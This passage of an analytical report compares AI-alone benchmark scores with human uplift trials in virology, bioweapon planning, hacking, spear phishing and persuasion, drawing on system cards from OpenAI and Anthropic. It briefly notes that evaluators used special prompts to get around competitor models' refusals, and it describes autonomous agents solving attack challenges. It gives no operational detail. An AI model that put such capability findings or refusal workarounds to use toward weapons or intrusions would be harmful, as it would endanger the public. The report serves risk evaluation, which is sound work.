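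Virologists who had a PhD or were studying for one wrote the 322 questions and reviewed each other's work. Every question describes a laboratory situation in detail, sometimes with an image, and lists four to ten statements. An answer counts as correct only if it selects every true statement and no false ones. Random guessing would succeed about once in 16 attempts on a question with four statements and once in 1,024 on a question with ten.

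The expert baseline came from 36 virologists, who answered questions in their own areas of expertise and could use the internet. They averaged 22.1%. According to the announcement *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and beat 94% of the virologists (about 34 of the 36) when compared with each one only on questions in that person's specialty.

Many of OpenAI's own figures for the test are not comparable with these. In its early 2025 system cards, the company used 350 questions, each with a single correct choice, on which the average human score was 40% and o1 scored 59%. Comparing that 59% with the virologists' 22.1% would greatly exaggerate the model's lead.

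Center for AI Safety's *AISN 52 An Expert Virology Benchmark* says the results suggest that AI has surpassed human experts in practical virology knowledge. This is a fair reading for knowledge that can be tested in writing, even though o3 got more than half of the questions wrong. The announcement calls for strong safeguards on the next generation of models, because troubleshooting advice could also help someone misuse a virus.

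The test does not measure how much a novice would benefit, because no novice took it, with or without a model. The virologist who wrote each question had already noticed that something was wrong, picked out the relevant details, supplied the image and listed the possible explanations. Novices in a laboratory would have to do all this themselves, then judge the model's reply and carry it out. They might therefore benefit much less from o3 than its score suggests, or they might improve a great deal because they would know so little without it. The comparison between o3 and virologists is consistent with either outcome. A 2026 study of novices by Zhang and colleagues began to measure uplift on questions of this kind.

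### "On the cusp"

OpenAI still drew conclusions about novices from model-alone scores. In February 2025 it wrote in the deep research system card that several biology evaluations showed its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. It based this on automated tests and the views of specialists. The research agent scored up to 62% on the single-choice virology questions and 72% on tacit knowledge, but only 28% on the short-answer version of ProtocolQA. Experts who had used it thought it would not fully enable the average novice, which is compatible with "on the cusp" because a model can help people meaningfully without making them capable of the whole project.

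OpenAI repeated the phrase two months later in its *o3 and o4-mini System Card*, where the biology evidence consisted of four question sets, with no participant arm. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) chose the o3 report as one of three to review because their documentation was among the most detailed that spring, so brevity does not explain the lack of a participant arm.

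In July 2025 OpenAI designated ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out computer tasks for a user, "High" in biology as a precaution. It based this decision on model-alone results, which it had used in 2024 to conclude that o1-preview could not meaningfully help novices. That earlier conclusion requires evidence that the model fails even when testers try hard to get its best performance. A precautionary designation requires only enough evidence that meaningful help to novices can't be ruled out. Scores above the expert baseline meet that requirement, although they may lead a company to restrict a model that novices could not have used effectively.

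Some of the later testing also made it difficult to compare developers. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) covers two models that anyone can download. On the long written questions, OpenAI ran its own models with web browsing and three Chinese competitors without it. It also used special prompts to get around the competitors' refusals, while the helpful-only versions of its own models did not refuse.

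### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) again reports a precautionary "High" designation. OpenAI regards wet lab skills, especially tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, as one of the main obstacles for novices. It used four tests of those skills and compared Astra's scores with thresholds based on experts. One test, TroubleshootingBench, has 156 questions about protocols that scientists had used in their own laboratories and that are not available online.

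| Test | Expert threshold | Astra | Astra, refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% |
| ProtocolQA, short answers | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% | 48.44% | 63.46% |

OpenAI counted three of the four as above the threshold. Whether the tacit knowledge result is above it depends on how refusals are scored. The set has 60 questions, so the two scores correspond to 38 correct answers and 16 refusals or evasive replies. OpenAI counted those 16 as correct to get an upper bound. Leaving them out, as SecureBio did in its own tests of Astra, gives 38 out of 44, or 86%, which is still above 80%. Testing a helpful-only version would have given a more direct answer, and OpenAI did use one for some of its tests of more advanced biological abilities.

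The 80% threshold for tacit knowledge is the experts' consensus score, while the other thresholds represent a single strong expert. If the tacit-knowledge threshold also represented a single strong expert, it would be the 63% from the 2025 cards, and Astra would match it without any adjustment. OpenAI also changed its label for the 54% on ProtocolQA, from a consensus score in 2025 to an 80th-percentile score in 2026.

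The tests are also becoming less useful for comparing models. OpenAI wrote that the tacit-knowledge set and TroubleshootingBench may be saturated, meaning that newer models can no longer score much higher, and that it might retire both. Small question sets also give imprecise results. If the 60 tacit-knowledge questions are a sample of all possible questions, the margin of error around 63% is about 12 points either way.

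OpenAI published no results from participants in the biology section of the Astra card. It cited "previous wet-lab uplift studies" as part of its evidence without giving their scores, and said that further studies of this kind might change the "High" designation. The deep research card has no participant arm for biology either, and the o3-mini card has only the seven experts' opinions.

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from another developer, describes a trial that did include novices. It tested whether novices planning how to recreate a dangerous virus got more help from a version of Beam than from Kimi K3, a Chinese model. The developer cited the small sample and a significant outlier, and concluded that neither model offered novices material uplift. Given those limitations, it would have been safer to call the result inconclusive.

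## Hacking, phishing and persuasion studies, 2024 to 2026

A model can attempt a hacking exercise or write a fraudulent email by itself, though it can't handle a virus sample. Outside biology, researchers can therefore give people and models the same task and count successes the same way, but few of the studies from 2024 to 2026 fully did so.

### Meta's hacking volunteers

In July 2024 Meta tested its Llama 3 models both alone and with human users. In *CYBERSECEVAL 3*, Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2024) recruited 62 Meta employees for the tests with users. Half specialized in attacking computer systems, and the other half, the "novices", had technical backgrounds but no security expertise.

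Wan and colleagues had each volunteer spend an hour on a simulated attack with search engines but no model, then an hour on a different attack of similar difficulty with Llama 3 405B as a chatbot. With the model, novices completed 22% more phases of the attack and spent about nine minutes less on each, while experts completed 6% fewer phases. Neither difference in completed phases was statistically significant, and no novice finished every phase of either attack.

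The 22% is a relative increase, reported without a confidence interval, and Wan and colleagues warned that their design could detect only large effects. The study also lacked a randomised comparison. Everyone used the model in the second hour, so practice may have made it look more helpful than it was. Other problems could have made it look less helpful. Meetings left some volunteers short of time in the second hour, and some hesitated to interrupt the model's long answers because they wanted to leave a complete record for the observers.

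In the autonomous part of their study, Wan and colleagues had Llama 3 models attack a practice server in 85 runs, with no person choosing the steps. The models surveyed the target well but never broke in. Wan and colleagues had not tried advanced prompting methods, and noted that a skilled user might get further.

The two parts covered similar stages of an attack, but on different machines and with different scoring. The human score was the number of phases completed, while three language models judged how many challenges the autonomous runs completed. A shortfall calculated from these results would therefore be meaningless. The results are at least compatible, since a model that could not break in alone would probably help its users little.

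### Four kinds of phishing email

*CYBERSECEVAL 3* also tested phishing, but used a language model to simulate the victim. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) tested spear phishing (fraud by messages tailored to the recipient) on real people. They recruited 101 people around universities, told them to expect targeted marketing emails, and debriefed them afterwards. They sent each person one of four kinds of email, chosen at random, and recorded whether the person clicked the link.

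The group sizes and clicks in this table are the whole numbers that fit the published rates and the total of 101.

| Email | Recipients | Clicks | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control (adapted from ordinary spam) | 26 | 3 | 11.5% |
| Written by human experts | 24 | 13 | 54.2% |
| AI alone | 26 | 14 | 53.8% |
| AI with a person in the loop | 25 | 14 | 56.0% |

This design gives both an uplift and a shortfall. People with AI did 1.8 percentage points better than experts without it and 2.2 points better than the AI alone, so the shortfall is slightly negative. But 14 people clicked in each of the two AI groups, and the rates differ only because one group had one more member. Elsewhere in the paper, Heiding and colleagues report the two group sizes the other way round, which would put the AI alone slightly ahead.

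The 95% confidence interval for the person's contribution runs from about −25 to 29 points. A very large effect in either direction is therefore unlikely, but the near-tie does not show that the two methods are equally good. Heiding and colleagues chose their sample size to detect a large effect, such as the difference between the control email and the others. Detecting a 10-point improvement on the AI's rate would take about 380 people in each group.

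A near-tie was also likely because the human reviewers changed so little. The researchers checked their own tool's emails. They edited the text of 48% of the human-assisted emails, and three-quarters of those edits were minor, such as replacing a word or two. They corrected the background research on the recipient in 8% of cases. The comparison shows roughly what light editing adds to a finished draft. A novice starting with an empty chat window would have a much harder job. Even the "AI alone" emails benefited from long instructions that the researchers had refined through extensive testing.

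A better email also might not have raised the click rate much. Only 60 of the 101 participants clicked or claimed their reward within a week, and Heiding and colleagues suspected that some of the others did not check their email regularly. If the same proportion was active in the two AI groups, they had about 30 active participants between them, of whom 28 clicked.

The tie with human experts needs a similar qualification, because everyone in the expert group received the same email, written to suit students and researchers in any field, while the AI emails drew on research about each recipient. Experts might have done better by writing to each person individually, but that would have taken much longer. Heiding and colleagues needed about 34 minutes per person to research and write an email by hand, and less than three minutes to correct the AI's work. An attacker could gain a great deal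 from that time saving even if the click rate stayed the same.

People seem to have contributed more in 2023. Heiding and colleagues cite several studies from that year in which AI-written emails needed human help to match those of experts. They judged that 71% of their 2024 emails needed no changes to the text, compared with 25% of a 2023 set. But all the percentages for the 2023 set are multiples of 25, which suggests that it contained very few emails.

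### RAND's trial and its rerun

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute, commissioned RAND to run a larger hacking trial, reported in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026). Between September 2025 and January 2026, RAND randomly gave half of 157 participants access to AI tools. The models included OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. Participants were either novices or "technical" users, some with a background in cybersecurity, and they attempted three simulated attacks from start to finish.

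On the easiest attack, access to AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technical participants. Almost nobody completed the harder attacks, with or without AI. Aguirre and colleagues described the uplift in completed attacks as generally not statistically significant. If novices made up half of the participants, the margin of error on the novices' 18-point increase would be about 20 points either way, so the result is compatible with both no effect and a very large one.

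The gains for novices were greatest on the first questions of each attack. Aguirre and colleagues called this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that AI gave people some basic skills, or the motivation to continue, more than it helped them at every step. Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times as fast with AI, though this was not statistically significant either. Because the figure covers only people who finished, it understates the time saved if AI kept slower participants from giving up. Refusals also hindered participants, as they had in RAND's biology exercise. Half of the participants with AI met at least one refusal, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-ups.

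In June 2026 RAND published *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), which reran the same challenges without participants. The researchers used Claude Code, an Anthropic tool in which the model runs commands and reacts to the results itself. With the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models, it solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers included no meaningful security knowledge in their prompts and intervened only when processes got stuck. Most participants in the earlier trial had failed the harder challenges with eight hours to work on them.

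The trial participants used chatbots based on models from August 2025 or earlier, while the rerun used newer models and an agent tool. Either change could account for much of this large shortfall. Sperisen and colleagues also saw one model use progress that another model had already made on the same target, so at least one run did not start from scratch.

Other autonomous results from the period suggest that both changes mattered. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that performance in some areas was doubling every eight months, so newer models would be expected to do better. AISI later estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in the month the trial began, would succeed 80% of the time on hacking tasks that take experts 16 minutes. It limited how much text the model could process on each task, and acknowledged that this understated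 what leading models could do. The AI safety research firm Lyptus Research estimated that Opus 4.6, one of the models in the rerun, would succeed 50% of the time on tasks that take experts about three hours, as reported in The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The two estimates use different success rates and different sets of tasks, so only part of the difference reflects better models.

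There is also evidence that earlier models could do well as agents. Anthropic entered Claude in several hacking competitions in spring 2025, months before RAND's trial. Claude solved 19 of 20 challenges in one competition. In another, aimed at high school students, it solved 32 of 41 and finished in the top 3% of teams. These challenges were different from RAND's, but the results make it plausible that the chat window limited what RAND's participants could do. Running the trial's own models as agents on RAND's challenges would have tested this directly.

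Lyptus's results also show how much elicitation can change a model-alone score. When GPT-5.3 Codex could process five times as much text, the length of task it could complete with a 50% success rate rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours.

Sperisen and colleagues concluded that anyone able to install Claude Code could now solve these challenges. They did not test novices, but the inference is fairly strong because the researchers contributed so little. If an agent carries out the whole task, a novice who can install the tool, state the goal and avoid refusals should score close to what the model scores alone.

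Autonomous results have kept improving since the rerun's models came out. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in April 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could exploit vulnerabilities by itself in tasks that would take professionals days. In December, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), two OpenAI models completed an AISI test that simulates the computer network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. RAND's human results predate these models and are weak evidence of what a person could do with them.

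### People and agents on the same new challenges

Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, collected human and autonomous results at the same time. They followed 41 of the 95 people in a 24-hour university hacking competition. The participants, most of them undergraduates, had a chat assistant that offered a choice of models. The researchers also ran autonomous agents on the same 17 challenges, which were new and so could not have appeared in the models' training data.

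For about $96, the best agent scored 4,900 of 7,700 possible points, enough for second place among the human teams. Tang and colleagues attributed the gap between this agent and most teams mainly to how people used the assistant. After studying 2,299 chat messages, they concluded that poor prompts and missing context often limited the teams more than the model's reasoning did.

This is stronger evidence of a shortfall than RAND's pair of studies, but the conditions still differed. The agents could run commands and check the results themselves, while the participants worked through chat. All the agents used Claude models, while the participants were free to choose other models. The second-place result came from the best of the 12 combinations of agent software and model that Tang and colleagues tested, and one human team beat every agent. The weaker models scored poorly with all the agent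 software they ran on.

The competition could not measure uplift because it had no randomly assigned group without AI. Some participants with little experience used the assistant to learn unfamiliar concepts and solve challenges they could not otherwise have approached. They might have gained a lot from the assistant and still scored well below the best agent.

Commercial competitions have many more participants but weaker controls. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* (2026) describes a 72-hour event in which 120 teams used AI agents under human oversight and 958 teams had only people. About 73% of the AI teams solved at least one challenge, compared with 46% of the human-only teams. The AI teams' solve rate was 3.2 times that of the human-only teams across all participants, but 1.69 times among the top 5%. The best human-only team solved more challenges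 than the best AI team.

The article calls this possibly the largest "controlled" dataset of its kind, but the organisers did not assign teams to use AI at random. Teams that arrived with a working agent may have been more skilled or more committed. In a later competition by the same organiser, Hack The Box, 17 of the top 25 teams used agents and weaker teams mostly did not, according to Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team*. Comparing teams with and without agents in such an event would therefore attribute some of the users' skill to the AI. The 72-hour event does not provide a model-alone score either, because people supervised the agents.

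### Persuasion without assistance

Persuasion experiments have been much larger, but the most extensive one compares AI with people who had no AI help. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) analysed 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three of their four studies, participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, chatted with a human or AI persuader, and then rated their agreement again. The human persuaders included members of the public, winners of a persuasion tournament, elite debaters and professional canvassers.

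AI changed opinions more than any human group did. Elite debaters moved people 8.3 points towards the debater's position, compared with people who had chatted about a neutral topic, and AI moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did (95% confidence interval 3.1 to 6.1). In the fourth study, participants could donate some of a £1 bonus to charity. Canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence, and AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

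None of these results measures an uplift or a shortfall, because the human persuaders wrote their own messages. The closest thing to assistance was a coaching tool for 43 debaters who returned for a second round. Over about eight hours, they practised against the AI, reviewed their earlier conversations and saw what the AI would have written in their place. They then debated without it. Their persuasiveness rose by 1.0 point (interval −0.5 to 2.5), so the effect of the training is uncertain.

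The AI normally wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. In a further condition, Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human speed and length, and it did no better than the coached debaters (a difference of 0.0 points, interval −1.7 to 1.6). This hints that a person who pasted the model's full replies into the chat might keep most of the AI's advantage, while someone who rewrote them briefly could lose it. Adding a group of debaters with live access to the model would have tested this.

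AI's advantage over human persuaders also shrank with time. Among people who answered again five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was no longer distinguishable from zero.

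## Anthropic's participant trials beside its automated tests, 2025 to 2026

Anthropic has published participant trials and automated biology scores for successive Claude models, and has used both when choosing safeguards. Anthropic argued in *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) that quiz scores alone are not enough to judge the risk, and that tests should also involve real people and compare AI with the internet, the most accessible alternative.

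### Attack plans by novices

In trials reported in the first half of 2025, Anthropic asked novices to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. The fullest results are in Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan. One group had basic internet resources. The others also had a version of Claude with extended-thinking and research tools but no safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans with a detailed rubric.

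| Group | Average score | Ratio to internet-only |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | – |
| Internet and Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 |
| Internet and Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 |

The uplift was therefore 17 percentage points for Sonnet 4 and 38 for Opus 4. All participants had critical failures in their plans. The trial had no model-alone arm, so the shortfall cannot be calculated.

Anthropic had decided in advance that a ratio of up to 2.8 would keep the risk acceptable and that 5 or more would create significant additional risk. Opus 4's ratio of 2.53 was below the first threshold, but Anthropic considered it too close to be reassuring. The small groups justify that caution, because the true ratio could be well above 2.8. It could be anywhere from about 1.4 to 4.4 if the ± figures are 95% confidence intervals, or from about 1.8 to 3.6 if they are standard deviations among nine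 or so people.

The upper threshold was less useful. With an internet-only score of 25%, perfect plans would have given a ratio of only 4. Anthropic had also set an alternative, a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8, but participants could have reached it only if it meant an assisted score of 80%.

Ratios like these also depend heavily on the marking scheme. Anthropic had run the trial earlier for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with its own employees and outsiders from the company Sepal AI, according to *Anthropic progress from our Frontier Red Team*. Anthropic first published a ratio of about 2.1, according to the forum post *Anthropic releases Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking*. Deloitte later updated its rubric, and the ratio fell to 1.53, which halved the measured improvement from about 110% to 53% with no change in the model. Anthropic's *Strategic warning for AI risk* reports that, under the original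 marking, even the highest-scoring assisted plan contained mistakes that would lead to failure in the real world.

### The decision to apply ASL-3

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy ties safeguards to AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Until May 2025 the company had released all its models under ASL-2, which includes training a model to refuse dangerous requests. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* describes how ASL-3 adds defences against sophisticated non-state attackers. In biology, these include software that monitors conversations and blocks a narrow class of harmful content. The policy requires ASL-3 for a model that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

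Anthropic applied ASL-3 to Opus 4 and left Sonnet 4 at ASL-2. It had not concluded that Opus 4 crossed the threshold, but it explained in its report on the new safeguards that it could no longer rule this out, because the model had done so much better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on key evaluations.

Most of the other evaluations supported the same conclusion as the planning trial. Deloitte's biosecurity specialists questioned Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 for three days and found substantially increased risk from Opus 4 in parts of the acquisition process. Anthropic also ran two "long-form virology tasks", in which a model uses software tools to work through the design and laboratory planning of a pathogen project on its own. Anthropic treated a score below 0.5 as grounds for ruling out ASL-3 and a score above 0.8 as a sign that a model needed it. Opus 4 scored 0.83 and 0.72, and Sonnet 4 scored 0.55 and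 0.635.

One automated test found no difference between Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, although novices with Opus 4 had scored 21 points higher than novices with Sonnet 4. Deloitte had written 33 questions about biological weapons, and Anthropic counted how many each model answered better than human experts. Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 both managed 17, one fewer than the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both results are uncertain, because Anthropic considered the grading of the 33 questions unreliable and the Sonnet 4 participants had used an early version of the model that was probably weaker than the final one.

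Anthropic described the model taking this test as a proxy for an "uplifted novice". That assumes a novice would draw out all of the model's ability and add none of their own, which would make the shortfall between the model's results alone and a novice's results with its help zero by definition.

Anthropic also ran a small laboratory experiment in 2024 in which eight people followed basic biology protocols, some with Claude and some with only the internet. It found no sign of uplift, but everyone did surprisingly well, which left little room for the model to help. Anthropic concluded that tacit knowledge might be less of an obstacle than many had suggested, but acknowledged that eight people doing basic tasks are weak evidence for this.

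### Virology protocols by biologists

Anthropic's trials for its next models used a harder task and better-qualified participants. Anthropic was now also testing for ASL-4, which concerns substantial help to state weapons programmes with moderate resources. Biologists with PhD-level training, but no background in weapons or defence, wrote a complete protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus. Deloitte designed the trial and its 96-point rubric, which lists 18 possible critical failures. Any one of them would make the whole procedure fail.

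In November 2025, Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 reported an average score of 0.668 for participants with that model, 1.97 times the score of its internet-only arm, which implies an internet-only score of about 0.34. Participants with Opus 4 had scored 0.498 (a ratio of 1.82), and those with Claude 3.7 Sonnet 0.403 (a ratio of 1.32). Anthropic had registered two thresholds in advance as important signals of growing capability: a ratio above 2, or fewer than 4.5 critical failures on average. Opus 4.5 met neither, though its ratio was just short of 2; its participants averaged 5.8 critical failures. Anthropic kept the model at ASL-3 but wrote that the case for ruling out the next level was "less clear" than it would like.

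Three months later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reported a lower average score for the newer model, 0.52, with 6.6 critical failures. It also gave different figures for the Opus 4.5 trial, 0.61 and 5.6, with no reason alongside them. The figures for Opus 4 were unchanged apart from rounding.

Anthropic also lowered the threshold for critical failures from 4.5 to 1.8, after consulting experts about what would stop someone from carrying out a written protocol. Opus 4.6 was above both limits, so its result didn't change. Participants using the next model, Claude Mythos Preview, averaged 4.3 failures, which would have met the threshold Anthropic had registered for Opus 4.5 but not the new one. The new limit is defensible, since a protocol with four fatal errors still fails, but it makes the test less of an early warning and closer to a test of whether the protocol would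 work.

The table shows the participants' critical failures next to the scores of the models working alone. For comparison, virologists averaged 0.221 on the Virology Capabilities Test.

| Model | Days allowed | Participants' critical failures (of 18) | Long-form task 1, model alone | Long-form task 2, model alone | Virology Capabilities Test, model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 | 2 | 8.4 | 0.83 | 0.72 | above 0.221 |
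| Opus 4.5 | 4 | 5.6 | 0.845 | 0.912 | 0.477 |
| Opus 4.6 | 3 | 6.6 | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.483 |
| Mythos Preview | 3 | 4.3 | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.574 |

The columns cover different tasks, so the difference between them is not a shortfall. For the automated tests, Anthropic reported the highest score among several versions of each model, and its long-form scores are the best of five attempts. The participants' scores are averages, and participants worked with a single early version. Comparing a model's best attempt with its users' average attempt will tend to show a gap even if the two are equally able.

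### Was Opus 4.6 really less helpful?

Anthropic wrote that Opus 4.6 did better than Opus 4.5 across its biology tests but was slightly less helpful to participants. If so, a developer relying on automated scores would have wrongly ranked Opus 4.6 as the more helpful model.

However, the contrast depends on which automated tests are used. Opus 4.6 scored clearly higher than Opus 4.5 on questions about engineering harmless organisms (0.603 against 0.524). In computational biology, it passed the lower of Anthropic's two thresholds on all six tasks, while Opus 4.5 passed it on three. But Opus 4.6 scored slightly below Opus 4.5 on the long-form virology tasks, which are the closest to writing a virus protocol. The second of these tasks puts all four models in the same order as the participants' critical failures. On the Virology Capabilities Test, Opus 4.6 was ahead by 0.006, or about two questions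 in the published set of 322.

Most of these differences are too small to support a ranking. The first long-form task no longer distinguishes between models, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had scored 0.89 on it, higher than any model in the table. Mythos Preview did better than Opus 4.6 in both the automated tests and the trial. The tests and the trial give different results for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 mainly when the tests have little to do with virology.

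Chance could also explain the participants' results. Anthropic later disclosed in its system card for Mythos Preview that ten people used each of the two models. Protocols written with Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 critical failures, and the best had two. In a group of ten, one result that far from the average means the standard deviation was at least 1.6. Even if all ten people with Opus 4.5 had the same number of critical failures, a difference of one failure between the two averages would not be statistically significant at the 0.05 level.

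The two trials also differed in their participants and conditions. Participants had 16 hours of working time in both, but they could spread it over four days in the Opus 4.5 trial and three in the Opus 4.6 trial. The unexplained revision of the Opus 4.5 score, from 0.668 to 0.61, is nearly two-thirds as large as the difference between the two models' revised scores.

Comparing each group with its own internet-only arm removes some of these problems. An independent summary of the Mythos Preview card, *Section 2*, gives 0.27 as the lowest average score in the trial's chart, for a control group. If that group is the six-person internet-only arm that Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview shared, the ratio for Opus 4.6 is about 1.9. This is close to the 1.97 first reported for Opus 4.5 and slightly above the 1.8 that results from dividing Opus 4.5's revised score by the original internet-only score, so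 the apparent decline largely disappears on this measure.

A second trial also found no significant difference between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Anthropic had 20 molecular biologists with PhDs spend up to 20 hours designing new biological workflows, some with a model and some with only the internet. Those with a model scored about twice as high, but external experts did not broadly judge any single plan to be highly creative or likely to succeed. The gain of 0.08 on the automated creative biology questions therefore did not produce a detectable gain in the trial, although a trial of this size could easily miss a modest one.

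### Mythos Preview without a participant

For Mythos Preview, Anthropic graded the model's own protocols with the rubric it used for the participants. The cards for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 contain no comparable result. In five "agentic" runs, a helpful-only Mythos Preview worked on the virology task by itself with an expanded set of tools. Anthropic wanted to know whether this would close gaps in elicitation and tool use that it had seen among participants. (Its list of trial arms labels these runs "assisted", but elsewhere it calls the protocols "agentically-generated".)

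The five runs averaged 4.0 critical failures out of a possible 18, compared with 4.3 for the 12 participants who used the same helpful-only model. Individual runs ranged from 3 to 5 failures, so the 0.3 difference could easily be due to chance.

The model does slightly better when protocols are ranked individually. Anthropic placed the five runs between the 50th and 83rd percentiles of the participants' results, so every run was at least as good as the median participant's protocol, but the best two of the 12 participants beat all five. If the runs and the participants' protocols came from the same distribution, all five runs would reach the upper half about 7% of the time. According to *Section 2*, the runs also had the highest average rubric score in the trial, 0.68.

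This is one of the better-matched comparisons in biology because the task, rubric and model version were the same. However, the model-alone runs had more tools, so some of the model's small advantage may come from software that the participants didn't have.

The result also helps explain the table above. Mythos Preview scored 0.81 and 0.94 on the long-form virology tasks, yet biologists using it made more than four fatal errors per protocol. The model made almost as many in the agentic runs, where nobody was steering it. The gap between the high automated scores and the flawed protocols therefore comes mostly from the difference between the tasks, rather than from biologists failing to use what the model knew. Better elicitation might have improved the agentic runs, so they do not establish the model's limit.

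Expertise seems to have made a large difference in another trial Anthropic ran with Mythos Preview. Ten PhD-level biologists had up to 16 hours to describe a credible biological catastrophe in detail, and outside experts graded the results. No participant produced a plan without critical shortcomings, and neither did the model in an agentic run. In a separate exercise, more than a dozen specialists, including virologists and biosecurity researchers, explored similar scenarios with the model, and most arrived at a plan they thought had only narrow gaps.

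Here the best-qualified users appear to have added something that the model lacked. Anthropic called the model a "force-multiplier of existing capabilities". But the specialists judged plans they had helped to write, while independent graders marked the biologists' work, which weakens the evidence for a human contribution. The study also had no group of specialists working without the model, so the specialists' success does not show how much the model helped them.

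### When the threshold is about replacing experts

By the time it tested Mythos Preview, Anthropic had replaced its ASL thresholds for chemical and biological weapons with two new ones. CB-1 covers models that significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds produce known weapons of these types. CB-2 covers models that significantly help stronger groups, such as a moderately resourced team with expert backing, produce weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19. Anthropic intends CB-2 to mark a large gain in a team's abilities, comparable to having continuous access to a world-leading expert.

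The two thresholds require different measurements. CB-1 is about what people with little training can do, so the natural test compares novices who have the model with novices who have only the internet. But the participants in both of Anthropic's trials of Mythos Preview had PhD-level training, so the results provide little evidence about what a person with an undergraduate degree could do.

Anthropic wrote that it was hard to be confident whether Mythos Preview had crossed CB-1, but it applied real-time blocking and access controls anyway. With those safeguards in place, the exact size of the uplift mattered less to the decision than it had for Opus 4.

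The comparison with experts matters more for CB-2. If the danger is that a model could do the work of a specialist whom a team cannot recruit, developers need to know whether its work is as good as a specialist's. Comparing a model-alone arm with an expert baseline tests this directly. A large uplift among biologists would not be enough to show it, since a model can double their scores and still leave them far below the best specialists.

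Anthropic had one test of this kind, developed with the gene-therapy company Dyno Therapeutics. Mythos Preview analysed a small set of measurements, predicted how well other genetic sequences would work, and designed new ones. Dyno had given the same task to 57 people from the top of the American job market in this field since 2018, with two to three hours each. The model made eight attempts, with tool use limited to two hours. Its average score was higher than those of three-quarters of the participants on both prediction and design, but below the best.

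Anthropic concluded that the model could "notably uplift teams" doing such work. That is plausible, but nobody in the test used the model as an assistant, and leading specialists might gain very little from a model that performs about as well as they do. The model's match with strong specialists supports the narrower claim that a team without one could get comparable work on this task.

Besides completing set tasks, specialists tell colleagues when an idea will not work. Graders of the catastrophe scenarios found cases in which Mythos Preview had elaborated a participant's unworkable idea without questioning it. Anthropic concluded that the model could not yet separate workable from unworkable approaches well enough "to substitute for domain expertise". This weakness appears when a less expert person brings a bad question, so it may not appear in a model-alone test, where the evaluator supplies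 a sound one.

Anthropic also asked its panel of specialists to rate the model's usefulness from 0 to 4. A 3 meant the model was comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a 4 meant it offered rare insights like those of a world-leading expert. The median rating was 2, which Anthropic had defined as a meaningful signal for CB-1. Two biologists gave a 3. Nobody gave a 4, and Anthropic would have wanted at least a third of the panel to give that rating before treating the result as a signal for CB-2. Several specialists felt the model was most helpful in areas they knew least about, but one warned that people may not notice errors outside their own field.

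Ratings are a weak substitute for a direct test, which would give some teams a human specialist to consult and others the model, then have independent graders compare their plans. If both groups did equally well, the model would have replaced the specialist as the threshold describes. Anthropic's trials compared the model only with the internet or earlier models.

The choice of product also affects these comparisons. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) released one new model in two configurations, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Fable 5 is for general use and has additional safeguards that block tasks in high-risk areas such as biology. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, reports that a wide range of biology questions put to Fable 5 go to an older model, Opus 4.8. A trial of the public product would therefore partly measure Opus 4.8 and the filter, and evaluators could not fairly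 compare its results with the scores of an unrestricted Mythos 5 working alone.

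## The February 2026 comparison on the same biology questions

In February 2026, Zhang and colleagues published a study comparing people using models with the models alone on the same questions, which OpenAI had not done in its GPT-4 study. The researchers came from SecureBio, two universities and Scale AI, a company that produces training data and tests for AI developers.

### Participants and tasks

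The ten people who answered the written questions alternated between using the internet alone and using models as well, so differences between individuals matter less than they would with separate groups. However, a participant may have learned something from a model and used it on a later internet-only question, which would make the uplift look smaller.

The written questions came from six sets. Participants had up to an hour and a half for each question in four of them:

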